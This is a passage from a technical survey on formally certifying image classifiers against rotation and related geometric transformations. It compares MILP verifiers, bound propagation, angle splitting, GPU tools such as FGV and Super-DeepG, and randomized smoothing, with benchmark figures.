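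They measured how much each unit's limits affect solving time on a small convolutional MNIST network, certifying against pixel noise of up to 0.1. When they computed the limits only for noisy versions of the given picture, the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image and examined about two subproblems. When they computed the limits for all possible pictures and imposed the noise constraint afterwards, it took 58 seconds and examined about 650. Tighter pixel bounds should similarly help with rotation, since they narrow the limits of every unit that follows.

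### Letting the variable be a fraction

A MILP is hard to solve because of its whole-number variables. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes an ordinary LP, which solvers handle far faster. The unit from the example then has to satisfy y ≤ 2a and y ≤ x + 1 − a for some fraction a. The first constraint requires a to be at least y/2, and the second requires it to be at most x + 1 − y. Such an a exists when y/2 ≤ x + 1 − y, which simplifies to

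y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3.

This line runs from (−1, 0) to (2, 2). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x it encloses a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 2/3, which it reaches at a = 1/3. For general limits l and u, the upper line is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The three corners of the triangle are true input–output pairs of the ReLU. An LP always has a best solution at a corner, so a single relaxed unit does no harm by itself. Errors appear when several units interact. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 2, two units and this margin:

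y_1 = max(x, 0), y_2 = max(x − 1, 0), margin = 1.2 − y_1 + 2y_2.

The true margin is 1.2 when x is negative. It falls to 0.2 at x = 1 and climbs back to 1.2 at x = 2, so the label never changes. In the relaxed problem, however, y_1 can be as large as 4/3 at x = 1 while y_2 is 0. The LP therefore returns a minimum of 1.2 − 4/3, or about −0.13, and cannot certify the network even though it is robust.

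### Branch-and-bound over the units

A MILP solver closes this gap by applying branch-and-bound to units, as DeepG does to angles. It first solves the LP with all variables allowed to be fractional. If the minimum is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the solver picks an undecided unit and creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. It solves the LP for each, drops any subproblem whose minimum is positive, and splits the others again.

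In the example, the LP's best solution has a = 2/3 for the unit y_1, which the network cannot compute, so the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately. With a = 0, x is at most 0, both units output 0, and the margin is 1.2. With a = 1, y_1 equals x, and the smallest margin is 0.2, at x = 1. Both minima are positive, so this one split proves robustness. If the solver finds a solution with a negative margin in which every binary variable is 0 or 1, it has found a picture within the bounds that the network misclassifies.

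The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many units to split. But every split can double the number of subproblems, so k undecided units can lead to 2^k subproblems, or about 10^15 when k = 50.

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. A method that was fast on all such questions would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A set of test problems in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows why by translating 3-SAT, a classic NP-hard problem, into ReLU networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

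The translation gives each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause above can become

1 − max(0, r − p − q),

which is 0 when p and q are false and r is true, and 1 for every other combination. A second group of units excludes inputs strictly between 0 and 1. For instance, p − max(0, 2p − 1) is zero only if p is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The network can then add up the satisfied clauses, and the formula has a solution exactly when some permitted input makes the total equal the number of clauses. A verifier that answers this question has solved the formula.

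A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy instances. Ladner and colleagues' test set has 100 such formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the competing tools decided all of them. The translation behind the hardness argument needs one free input per variable. A rotation has only one parameter, but the pixel bounds supply the free inputs, because they let each pixel lie anywhere between its two lines, independently of the other pixels.

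In 2017, when most complete verifiers could handle only very small networks, Tjeng and colleagues checked networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Their program was a hundred to a thousand times as fast as Reluplex, a leading verifier of the time. For one MNIST network and pixel noise of up to 0.1, they found a misclassified noisy version of 4.38% of the test images and proved the network robust on the rest. They attribute their ability to check such large networks largely to the limits, which had already fixed the state of a high share of the units. Many of their networks had also been trained for robustness.

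### Bound propagation

Solving an LP for every rival label and every subproblem is slow for a large network. Bound propagation avoids the solver by enclosing each ReLU between one lower and one upper line, then combining these lines by substitution. The best-known versions are DeepPoly, which DeepG uses, and CROWN, which Super-DeepG uses.

For an undecided unit, the upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line can be any line y ≥ s · x with a slope s from 0 to 1, since all of these stay below the ReLU. DeepPoly chooses between the slopes 0 and 1 and takes whichever leaves the smaller area. In the two-unit example, the margin subtracts y_1, so the verifier replaces y_1 by its upper line. It adds 2y_2, so the verifier replaces y_2 by its lower line. The input of that unit runs from −2 to 1, mostly below zero, so DeepPoly takes the slope 0. This gives

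margin ≥ 1.2 − 2(x + 1)/3.

The right-hand side has its minimum, −0.8, at x = 2. The LP's bound was −0.13 because the LP includes both y_2 ≥ 0 and y_2 ≥ x − 1, whereas bound propagation uses a single linear lower bound on y_2.

In a deeper network, x is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, so the verifier replaces those with their lines too and continues back to the pixels. For rotation, it then replaces each pixel with its line in the angle. This leaves a single linear function of θ, which is smallest at one end of the range, so the verifier only has to evaluate it at the two ends. Almost all the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics cards do very fast.

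A refinement called α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent. With slope s for the second unit, the example becomes

margin ≥ 1.2 − 2(x + 1)/3 + 2s(x − 1).

At s = 1/3 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is −0.13 for every x. In this case, replacing DeepPoly's fixed slope with a better one gives the same bound as the LP, without a solver. No slope can reach the true minimum of 0.2, however, because the triangle itself is too large.

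Bound propagation is therefore incomplete. If its bound is negative, running it longer with the same lines will not change it. But it can replace the LP inside branch-and-bound, as it does in the verifier α,β-CROWN. This verifier splits units as a MILP solver would, bounds many subproblems at once on a graphics card, and adds further constraints to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks it can also call a MILP solver, with limits that α-CROWN has computed. The trade-off between speed and completeness is less severe than it was in 2017, because a tool can try the fast method first and split units only for the pictures it fails to certify.

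### What "exact" covers

A complete verifier is exact for the network and the set of pictures it is given. For pixel noise, this is exactly the set of pictures to be checked, because a limit on each pixel's change is a linear constraint. The MILP approach needs a set with flat sides, or a union of such sets, but the rotated versions of a picture form a curve. The verifier therefore has to check the larger set between the pixel bounds, and its answer is exact for that larger set.

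The pixel from the previous section, whose value rises from 0.20 at 0° to 0.31 at 3° and falls to 0.29 at 4°, illustrates the consequence. Suppose two pixels p and q both follow this curve, and the network's margin is 0.07 − (p − q). The two pixels are equal in every real rotation, so the margin is always 0.07. But the single lower and upper lines, 0.20 + 0.0225θ and 0.28 + 0.01θ, allow p to be 0.28 at 0° while q is 0.20. The exact minimum margin within these bounds is −0.01, so the verifier reports a counterexample.

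This network contains no ReLU at all, so the failure has nothing to do with how the verifier treats units. Tighter pixel bounds repair it. Adding the second upper line, 0.22 + 0.04θ, reduces the widest gap between the bounds to 0.055, at 2°. The minimum margin rises to 0.015, and the verifier certifies the picture. (This leaves out the small shift that makes the lines valid between samples.)

A user can test a reported counterexample with little computation. The solver returns an angle along with the pixel values, so the user can rotate the original picture by that angle and run the network on the result. If the label changes, the network does fail under rotation; otherwise, its robustness remains undecided, even though a complete verifier has given its final answer.

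A time limit also makes a complete verifier incomplete in practice. As Tjeng and colleagues note, it then settles only some of the questions, but a longer limit lets it settle more, whereas extra time does not improve the result of a single run of bound propagation.

Rounding is a further complication because many verifiers are based on exact real arithmetic, while computers run networks with a limited number of digits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated the required property on one type of hardware but satisfied it on another. Such cases lie extremely close to the boundary between two labels, but they still matter for a deterministic certificate because its guarantee strictly covers only the idealized network.

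### Rotation with a MILP verifier

Batten and colleagues tested their piecewise linear bounds with Venus, a complete verifier based on MILP. They used three MNIST networks from the first VNN-COMP (2020). MLP2 and MLP6 are fully connected, with two and six layers of 256 ReLUs each. CONV has two convolutional layers with roughly 20,000 ReLUs in total. For each network and transformation, they ran Venus on 50 random test images with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The computer had 28 cores and no graphics card. They did not split each transformation's range, so one set of bounds had to cover all of it.

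In each cell of the table, the first number is for single lines and the second for piecewise linear bounds.

| Network | Transformation | Certified | Counterexample found | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP2 | rotation, 5° | 26% / 28% | 74% / 72% | 0.7 / 3.7 |
| MLP2 | shearing, 0.2 | 20% / 26% | 80% / 74% | 1.2 / 12 |
| MLP2 | scaling, 1.1 | 24% / 24% | 76% / 76% | 1.1 / 51 |
| MLP2 | translation, 0.1 | 16% / 16% | 84% / 84% | 11 / 54 |
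| MLP6 | rotation, 15° | 0% / 2% | 12% / 32% | 1,602 / 1,253 |
| MLP6 | shearing, 0.5 | 0% / 0% | 16% / 68% | 1,591 / 778 |
| MLP6 | scaling, 1.3 | 0% / 0% | 24% / 78% | 1,404 / 727 |
| MLP6 | translation, 0.2 | 0% / 2% | 26% / 74% | 1,397 / 648 |
| CONV | rotation, 10° | 20% / 48% | 2% / 0% | 1,447 / 1,044 |
| CONV | shearing, 0.2 | 18% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 1,548 / 1,044 |
| CONV | scaling, 1.3 | 0% / 10% | 4% / 4% | 1,750 / 1,663 |
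| CONV | translation, 0.15 | 0% / 32% | 2% / 0% | 1,767 / 1,397 |

On CONV, piecewise linear bounds certify more than twice as many images as single lines for every transformation. They also reduce the average time despite adding constraints, apparently because fewer images reach the 30-minute limit. For rotation, 78% of the images were undecided with single lines and 52% with piecewise linear bounds. If every undecided image used the full 30 minutes, the decided images took three to four minutes on average with either kind of bound.

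On MLP2 the piecewise linear bounds hardly help and take several times as long. Batten and colleagues give two reasons for the small benefit. This network is the least robust of the three, so they tested it only on very small transformations, for which the pixel curves are almost straight. It also has few layers over which the advantage of tighter bounds can build up.

The results for MLP2 also show that some of the counterexamples cannot be real. With single lines, Venus found rotation counterexamples for 74% of the images, and with piecewise linear bounds it certified 28%. These shares add up to 102%, so if both runs used the same 50 images, at least one image has both a counterexample and a certificate. A sound certificate rules out any real rotation that changes the label, so that counterexample must be a picture that fits between the single lines but no rotation produces. For shearing,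 the shares add up to 106%, so at least three images have both.

With the piecewise linear bounds, the solver found more counterexamples on MLP6, for example 32% instead of 12% for rotation. These bounds enclose a smaller set of images, so the increase is almost certainly because the solver finished within the time limit more often. Nearly all the answers for this network were counterexamples, so it is unclear how many of its images are robust to real rotations of up to 15°.

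Batten and colleagues also ran Venus on a problem that Balunović and colleagues had set, rotation by up to 30° either way on an MNIST network trained for robustness. Here they did divide the range, into ten pieces. (They describe these as pieces of 3°, but ten pieces have to be 6° wide to cover the 60° range, and 6° is the width that Cohen and colleagues use to reproduce the test.)

| Pixel bounds | Verifier | Certified | Seconds per image |
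|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG's single lines | DeepPoly | 87.8% | – |
| Single lines | Venus | 90.8% | 37.9 |
| Piecewise linear | Venus | 92.9% | 28.3 |

The percentages are of the 98 images that the network classifies correctly, or 86, 89 and 91 images. Changing the verifier added three images, and changing the pixel bounds added two more. Not all of the first gain is due to the exact treatment of the network, because Venus also used constant limits on each pixel, and DeepPoly did not.

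On CIFAR-10, for rotation of up to 2° combined with shearing of up to 2%, DeepG certified 54.2% of the correctly classified images. Venus certified 65.0% with single linear bounds, taking 240 seconds per image, and 66.0% with piecewise linear bounds, taking 205 seconds. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the verifier. Batten and colleagues attribute this to having divided the range into small pieces, on which single linear bounds already fit well.

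The MILP approach is slow. With the same 6° pieces, Super-DeepG used bound propagation to certify 86 of the MNIST images in 1.14 seconds each. Venus with piecewise linear bounds certified five more but took about 25 times as long. The comparison is rough because Super-DeepG ran on a GPU and Venus on CPUs. Cohen and colleagues could not run the MILP verifier and relied on the published figures. They conclude that it "has a hard time scaling up to large neural networks".

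### How large a network complete verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and the organizers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools in 2025 had converged on combining branch-and-bound with bound propagation on graphics cards. The same was true in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in both years, and in 2026 it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

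These are some of the 2026 results on networks that process images, with the best tool for each:

| Network | Parameters | Questions decided | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes |
| Indoor scenes, camera motion | 0.5–7.4 million | 99 of 100 | 3.5 minutes |

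(CIFAR-100 has the same picture size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.) The first two rows best show what complete verifiers can do, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets of questions, had removed images that plain CROWN could already certify. Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much branching adds. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting any unit. It proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 127. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics card.

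The result for VGG-16 is less impressive than the network's 138 million parameters suggest. Some of its 18 questions let only a single pixel change, so most units are known to be on or off from the start. Others let all 150,528 input values change. A rotation alters nearly every pixel, often by a lot, so success on this benchmark does not show that the same tools could certify VGG-16 over a useful range of angles. The record for network size also hasn't moved recently, since VGG-16 was already the largest network in the 2025 competition.

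Vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of non-linear step. The two in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 questions about them, while the next best, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT's lead is hard to judge because the α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed these questions, had filtered out nearly all images with known counterexamples and warns that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

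Some questions remain undecided even on networks trained to be easy to certify. To build another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with pixel noise and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, including 14% of those for one network. The undecided questions took about 35 days of computing.

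The benchmark closest to rotation uses indoor scenes, where a camera moves forward or turns about a vertical axis. The verifier receives constant lower and upper limits for each pixel, and the best tools decided 99 of 100 questions. But the camera turns by only about 0.00025° either way, so covering ±30° would take 120,000 separate runs for each picture.

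## Splitting the range of angles and computing in parallel

In angle splitting, the certifier divides the rotation range into sub-intervals, then bounds the pixels and checks the network separately for each one. The label holds over the whole range if every sub-interval passes, but the image stays uncertified if any fails. The camera benchmark would require an extreme form of this, with thousands of short runs to cover ±30°.

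All the certifiers that leave the network unchanged need to split the range of angles once it is wide. Durand and colleagues certified MNIST images against a camera turning sideways, using one set of piecewise linear bounds for the whole range. They certified 76% of images for a range of 1°, 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and none for 10° or more. The network's label may really change for some of the images that weren't certified, but part of the problem is that the pixel curves bend too much over a wide range for a few lines to follow. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the same reason for splitting, that the region enclosing the rotated pictures becomes too coarse.

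For the pixel whose values are 0.20, 0.26, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.29 at 0° to 4°, the lower line over the whole range lies up to 0.055 below the samples. If we cut the range at 2° and fit a new line to each half, the largest gap falls to 0.01 in the first half and 0.015 in the second. Constant bounds improve less in the first half, from 0.11 apart to 0.10. In general, halving a short piece halves the distance between constant bounds, but it roughly quarters the gap between a line and the curve, as long as the curve has no corner there.

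Shorter pieces also narrow the limits inside the network, so more ReLUs are known in advance to be always active or always inactive. They also keep copies of a digit at very different angles out of the same run. Mohapatra and colleagues showed that covering such copies together can make certification impossible.

### What the pieces cost

A range of width R contains K = R/w pieces of width w, and the total is

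time per image = K × (time to bound the pixels for one piece + time to check the network on it).

For ±30°, K is 10 with pieces of 6° and 60 with pieces of 1°.

Either term in the brackets can dominate. For the residual networks of Balunović and colleagues, checking took far longer than bounding. For the camera motions of Durand and colleagues, computing the bounds on CIFAR-10 took 1,859 seconds on average and the MILP verifier took 41 seconds. On a dataset of traffic signs, the bounds took 293 seconds and the verifier 5,324. A faster way to bound pixels would therefore greatly reduce the total computation on CIFAR-10 but hardly change it on the traffic signs.

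The formula treats the pieces as independent, so they are easy to spread over many processors, but it does not use what neighbouring pieces have in common. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* describes a way to reuse work between them. The verifier first proves the label for a box of values at some intermediate layer. If a later piece's values at that layer stay inside the box, the verifier can skip the rest of the network. For rotation, the method builds these boxes around evenly spaced angles. A certifier could also keep wide pieces that pass and divide only those that fail, but the experiments below use pieces of equal width.

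The formula also allows two approaches. Batten and colleagues split the range of angles into a few wide pieces and spend a long time on each, computing tight bounds and running an exact check. The opposite approach is to use loose bounds that take almost no time to compute, and to make the pieces so short that the looseness no longer matters.

### The Fast Geometric Verifier

Yang and colleagues took that approach with their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV). It computes two constant limits for each pixel by interval arithmetic, without a solver. It is fast because it arranges the calculation so that a graphics card can process every pixel of thousands of images together.

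Computing the pixels in parallel is difficult because each pixel of the rotated picture depends on different original pixels, and on more of them where the traced-back point moves further. Older programs therefore processed the pixels one by one. FGV makes the work uniform by computing a weight for every pair of a rotated and an original pixel, though nearly all of these weights are zero.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the steps by scaling a picture of three by three pixels. The same picture works for a rotation of up to 1° either way:

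| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Bottom | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

FGV first traces the right-hand pixel of the middle row, at (1, 0), back to the original image. Its inverse coordinates are u′ = cos θ, between 0.9998 and 1, and v′ = −sin θ, between −0.0175 and 0.0175.

Next, FGV puts these intervals into the interpolation formula to get a lower and an upper limit for the weight of each original pixel. It then multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the results:

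| Original pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, middle row | 0.51 | 0.982 to 1 | 0.501 to 0.510 |
| Right, top row | 0.42 | 0 to 0.0175 | 0 to 0.007 |
| Right, bottom row | 0.45 | 0 to 0.0175 | 0 to 0.008 |
| Middle column, all three | 0.49 to 0.62 | at most 0.0002 each | below 0.0001 in total |

The pixel's limits are 0.501 and 0.525. Its true values run only from 0.508 to 0.510, so the interval is about fifteen times too wide, mainly because interval arithmetic lets the weights add up to more than one. For a rotation of up to 0.1° either way, the interval is about a tenth as wide.

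For an MNIST digit, the full table has 784 × 784, or about 615,000, weights. Typically, more than 99% of them are zero, so FGV keeps only the nonzero ones in a list. It also stores the position of each nonzero weight and how many belong to each rotated pixel, to determine which products to add together.

The weights depend on the angles and the image's size but not its content, so FGV computes the list once for each piece and uses it for every image in the batch. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the batch was the whole test set of 10,000 images. DeepG cannot share its work this way because its lines are fitted to each image's curves.

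The table of weights could take up too much memory for larger pictures, because the published pseudocode fills in the whole table before dropping the zeros, and the table's size grows with the fourth power of the picture's width. At 224 by 224 pixels it would have 2.5 billion entries, or about 20 gigabytes for both limits in single precision, unless the program worked through it in parts.

FGV propagates the pixel limits through the network by interval bound propagation (IBP), the form of bound propagation that needs the least computation, in which each value has two constant limits. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both limits. The whole pass takes roughly as much computation as running the network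 twice.

IBP loses the connection between values that change together. The two-unit network of the previous section shows the effect, with x in place of the angle:

y_1 = max(x, 0), y_2 = max(x − 1, 0), margin = 1.2 − y_1 + 2y_2.

If we cut the range of x, from −1 to 2, at 0 and at 1, every unit is decided on every piece. Linear bound propagation then finds the exact minimum margins, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which are all positive, so three pieces are enough to prove robustness. IBP finds lower bounds of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8. The last is negative because IBP combines the highest y_1, at x = 2, with the lowest y_2, at x = 1. Cutting that piece into six raises its lowest bound to 0.03, so IBP needs eight pieces in total.

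IBP's error shrinks in proportion to the width of the piece, so in exact arithmetic it can certify any image whose margin stays above zero at every angle if the pieces are narrow enough. Splitting can completely replace tight bounds, but it then requires more pieces.

### Super-DeepG against DeepG

Cohen and colleagues wanted both tight bounds and many pieces, so Super-DeepG computes DeepG's lines on a graphics card. They compared the two tools on the networks of Balunović and colleagues, using the first 100 test images and the same pieces for both. In each cell with two numbers, the first is for DeepG and the second for Super-DeepG.

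| Transformation | Pieces | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 60 | 98% / 98% | 210.72 / 0.40 |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 10 | 86% / 86% | 48.38 / 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 20 | 65% / 65% | 2,389.70 / 7.58 |
| MNIST, scaling ±2% | 1 | 98% / 99% | 4.25 / 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 2 | 69% / 75% | 248.13 / 0.83 |
| MNIST, shearing ±2% | 1 | 98% / 100% | 4.30 / 0.16 |
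| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 2 | 69% / 69% | 278.29 / 0.71 |
| MNIST, translation by up to 1 pixel in each direction | 100 | 98% / 98% | 460.93 / 1.34 |

The first row has the largest speed-up, a factor of 526. For CIFAR-10 rotation the factor is 315. DeepG's times also fit the cost formula well. Whatever the transformation, DeepG takes between 3.5 and 4.8 seconds per piece on MNIST and between 119 and 139 seconds per piece on CIFAR-10.

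Super-DeepG was slower when the MNIST rotation range was split into 10 pieces than into 60, because Cohen and colleagues ran the 10 wider pieces with 1,000 samples and a tighter tolerance. With ten samples, the 10 pieces took 0.13 seconds. The same change reduced the CIFAR-10 rotation time from 7.58 to 1.90 seconds, and no certificates were lost in either test.

These speedups come from several changes at once. DeepG cannot use a graphics card, so it ran on a 20-core processor, while Super-DeepG ran on an Nvidia V100. Super-DeepG also checked the network on the graphics card, so part of the gain is unrelated to the pixel bounds. Cohen and colleagues add that DeepG ran more slowly for them than in its original paper, partly because their processor was weaker.

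Yang and colleagues had also timed DeepG, on a newer machine. It took 19 seconds per image for MNIST rotation and 78 seconds for CIFAR-10 rotation, over the same ranges and with the same certified shares of 86% and 65%. If their settings matched those of Cohen and colleagues, Super-DeepG would be about 17 and 10 times as fast on these two tests, rather than 42 and 315 times. Super-DeepG is still faster, but how much faster depends heavily on how one runs DeepG.

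### Few wide pieces or many narrow ones

With 6° pieces on MNIST, the piecewise linear bounds and MILP verifier of Batten and colleagues certified 91 images, and Super-DeepG certified 86. With 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98, all the images that the network classifies correctly. On this test, shortening the pieces added 12 images, more than the 5 added by combining tighter bounds with an exact verifier.

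They also took less time, 0.40 seconds per image compared with 28.3, but the piecewise linear figures come from the original paper and were measured on a computer without a graphics card.

Extra precision within a piece had little value once the pieces were short. For the 1° pieces, Cohen and colleagues increased the number of samples from 10 to 1,000 and the number of sub-intervals for the shift from 250 to 14,500. The time rose from 0.40 to 8.54 seconds, and the tool certified the same 98 images.

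The comparison with FGV uses many more pieces. For ±10° on CIFAR-10, pieces of 1° require 20 runs, pieces of 0.0125° require 1,600 and pieces of 0.0002° require 100,000. Cohen and colleagues tested both tools on networks that Yang and colleagues had trained specifically for FGV, and on networks without such training. Each cell in the table gives the number of pieces, the certified share and the seconds per image. For FGV on the last three networks, the table shows the setting at which further splitting stopped helping or was no longer possible.

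| Network and rotation | FGV | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST ±30°, trained for FGV | 240; 94.2%; 0.002 | 30; 94.3%; 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 ±10°, trained for FGV | 100,000; 63.2%; 1.04 | 1,600; 63.1%; 0.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet ±5°, trained for FGV | 10,000; 13.1%; 0.79 | 125; 13.0%; 1.28 |
| MNIST ±30°, other training | 24,000; 70%; 2.81 | 60; 98%; 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 ±10°, other training | 1,000,000; 23%; 44.4 | 20; 65%; 1.90 |
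| Tiny ImageNet ±5°, other training | 50,000; 10%; 10.9 | 500; 18%; 3.73 |

On the first three networks, Cohen and colleagues adjusted Super-DeepG's pieces until both tools certified about the same share of images. On CIFAR-10, the two tools take almost exactly the same total time. FGV handles a piece in about 0.01 milliseconds and Super-DeepG in 0.6, but FGV needs about sixty times as many pieces. On MNIST, FGV needs only eight times as many and is far faster overall.

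On networks without this training, splitting the range into more pieces does not make up for FGV's loose bounds. For CIFAR-10 rotation, FGV certified 6% of images with 10,000 pieces, 19% with 100,000 and 23% with a million. Using ten million pieces took 443 seconds per image and did not raise that percentage. Super-DeepG certified 65% of images with 20 pieces.

It is unclear why FGV stops at 23%, since interval bounds should keep improving as the pieces shrink. Rounding may be part of the reason, because with ten million pieces, no pixel's traced-back point moves by more than a millionth of a pixel's width within a piece, which is about as fine as single-precision numbers can represent. Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, though, because on MNIST the certified share stops rising at pieces more than a thousand times as wide. The 23% is therefore best read as a limit of this program on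 this network, and other implementations of interval bounds might exceed it.

The last row of the table gives the most advanced rotation result in this line of work for a network without special training for geometric changes. The Tiny ImageNet network comes from the 2024 verification competition and classifies 59 of the 100 test images correctly. Super-DeepG certified 18 of those 59 for ±5°. FGV certified 10 and ran out of memory when the researchers halved its pieces again. Cohen and colleagues report no attack on this network, so we do not know how many of the other 41 images are robust. For scaling and shearing by up to 2%, the two tools certified almost the same shares (36% and 35% for scaling, 48% and 47% for shearing), but Super-DeepG took about a third of the time.

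### Rotation combined with other changes

A camera that tilts usually also moves closer or sideways. When a certificate covers several parameters at once, the pieces become small boxes, and their number is the product of the numbers for each parameter:

K = K_1 × K_2 × … × K_d.

The settings of Yang and colleagues show how quickly this product grows. These are FGV's own times, on an Nvidia A100 and on networks trained for it:

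| Transformation | Pieces | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 240 | 0.00045 |
| MNIST, rotation ±5°, scaling ±5%, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 80 × 20 × 2 × 1 = 3,200 | 0.0048 |
| MNIST, translation by up to 2 pixels in each direction | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 0.0090 |
| MNIST, rotation, scaling and shearing by up to 2° or 2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 64 × 16 × 16 × 1 × 1 = 16,384 | 0.024 |
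| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 100,000 | 0.465 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±1°, scaling ±1%, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 400 × 400 × 4 × 1 = 640,000 | 2.725 |

The time is roughly proportional to the number of pieces, at 1.4 to 1.9 microseconds per piece on MNIST and 4 to 5 on CIFAR-10. This also explains why FGV's advantage over DeepG varies so much in Yang and colleagues' measurements, from a factor of about 42,600 for MNIST rotation to 60 for the last row of the table. That row covers only a tenth of the angles in the row above but needs more than six times as many pieces.

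Adding shifts in both directions to that last test, with 400 pieces for each, would raise the number to about 100 billion. At FGV's speed, certifying one image would take about five days.

Linear bounds should be more useful with more than one parameter, because the reduction in the number of pieces also multiplies. If they needed a sixtieth as many pieces for each parameter, they would need 1/3,600 as many for two. However, each piece would take longer, since the search for the shift would also have to cover every parameter. Cohen and colleagues tested translation, which has two parameters, but did not test rotation combined with another change, so this advantage is still a guess.

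### How much of the cost was avoidable

Yang and colleagues measured what slowed the older tools by timing the code that Mohapatra and colleagues wrote to compute constant pixel limits under rotation. That code took 33 seconds for a batch of 256 MNIST images. FGV's version took 0.25 seconds on a CPU, processing one image at a time, and 0.003 seconds on a GPU, processing the whole batch at once. Reorganizing the calculation made it more than 130 times as fast, and the GPU and batching contributed another factor of about 85. Neither program uses an LP solver, so the older code was slow only because of how it did its arithmetic. Propagating the limits through the network took only 0.004 seconds.

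Parallel computation also accounts for most of Durand and colleagues' speed-up in computing piecewise linear bounds. Even with as many search steps as the original, their version took 13 seconds instead of 88 for a 5° rotation on MNIST.

In the first row of the comparison, Super-DeepG uses the same pieces as DeepG and certifies the same share in less than 0.2% of the time, so almost all of DeepG's running time in that test was avoidable. We don't know how much of it was due to the LP solver, because Cohen and colleagues did not time the solver, the search and the network check separately, or run Super-DeepG without a graphics card.

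Durand and colleagues call high running times "intrinsic" to complete verifiers that use branch-and-bound. That may be true for a wide piece, where such a verifier has many undecided units to split. But Super-DeepG certified every correctly classified image in the MNIST rotation test without a complete verifier.

Better code and hardware reduce the time per piece, but the number of pieces depends on the pixel curves, the network's margin, the slack in the bounds and the number of parameters. Pieces of 1° were enough for the small CIFAR-10 network, while the Tiny ImageNet network needed pieces of 0.02°, and even then fewer than a third of its correctly classified images were certified. Covering ±30° at that width would take 3,000 pieces, or about 22 seconds per image at Super-DeepG's speed. Adding scaling, also split into 3,000 pieces, would bring the total to nine million, or about 19 hours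 per image.

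## Randomized smoothing over the rotation angle and the cost of sampling

Randomized smoothing classifies a picture by taking a vote over the base classifier's predictions on randomly rotated copies. It needs no pixel bounds and no division of the range of angles. The random angles follow a normal distribution centred on 0°, with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. With σ = 30°, about two thirds of the angles lie within ±30° and about 95% within ±60°.

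If the camera tilts slightly, the copies cover almost the same angles as before, so the vote changes little even where the base classifier is erratic. Fischer and colleagues tried this on ordinary networks without special training. They used 1,000 random angles with σ = 30° for each vote, and their attack used the worst of 100 random angles within ±30°.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Base classifier under attack | Vote under attack | Seconds per vote |
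|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 73% | 99% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 26% | 85% | 0.95 |
| ImageNet | 76% | 56% | 76% | 5.43 |

The vote recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. But the attack searched for angles that were bad for the base classifier, so an attack aimed at the vote might do more damage. Withstanding an attack also doesn't prove that the vote is robust to every angle.

### How far the vote is stable

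The proof comes from a theorem that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019 for random pixel noise. Fischer and colleagues generalized it to transformations that compose, meaning that two in a row equal a single one with the parameters added:

R(R(x, γ), β) = R(x, γ + β).

Ideal rotations have this property, and rotations of digital pictures have it approximately.

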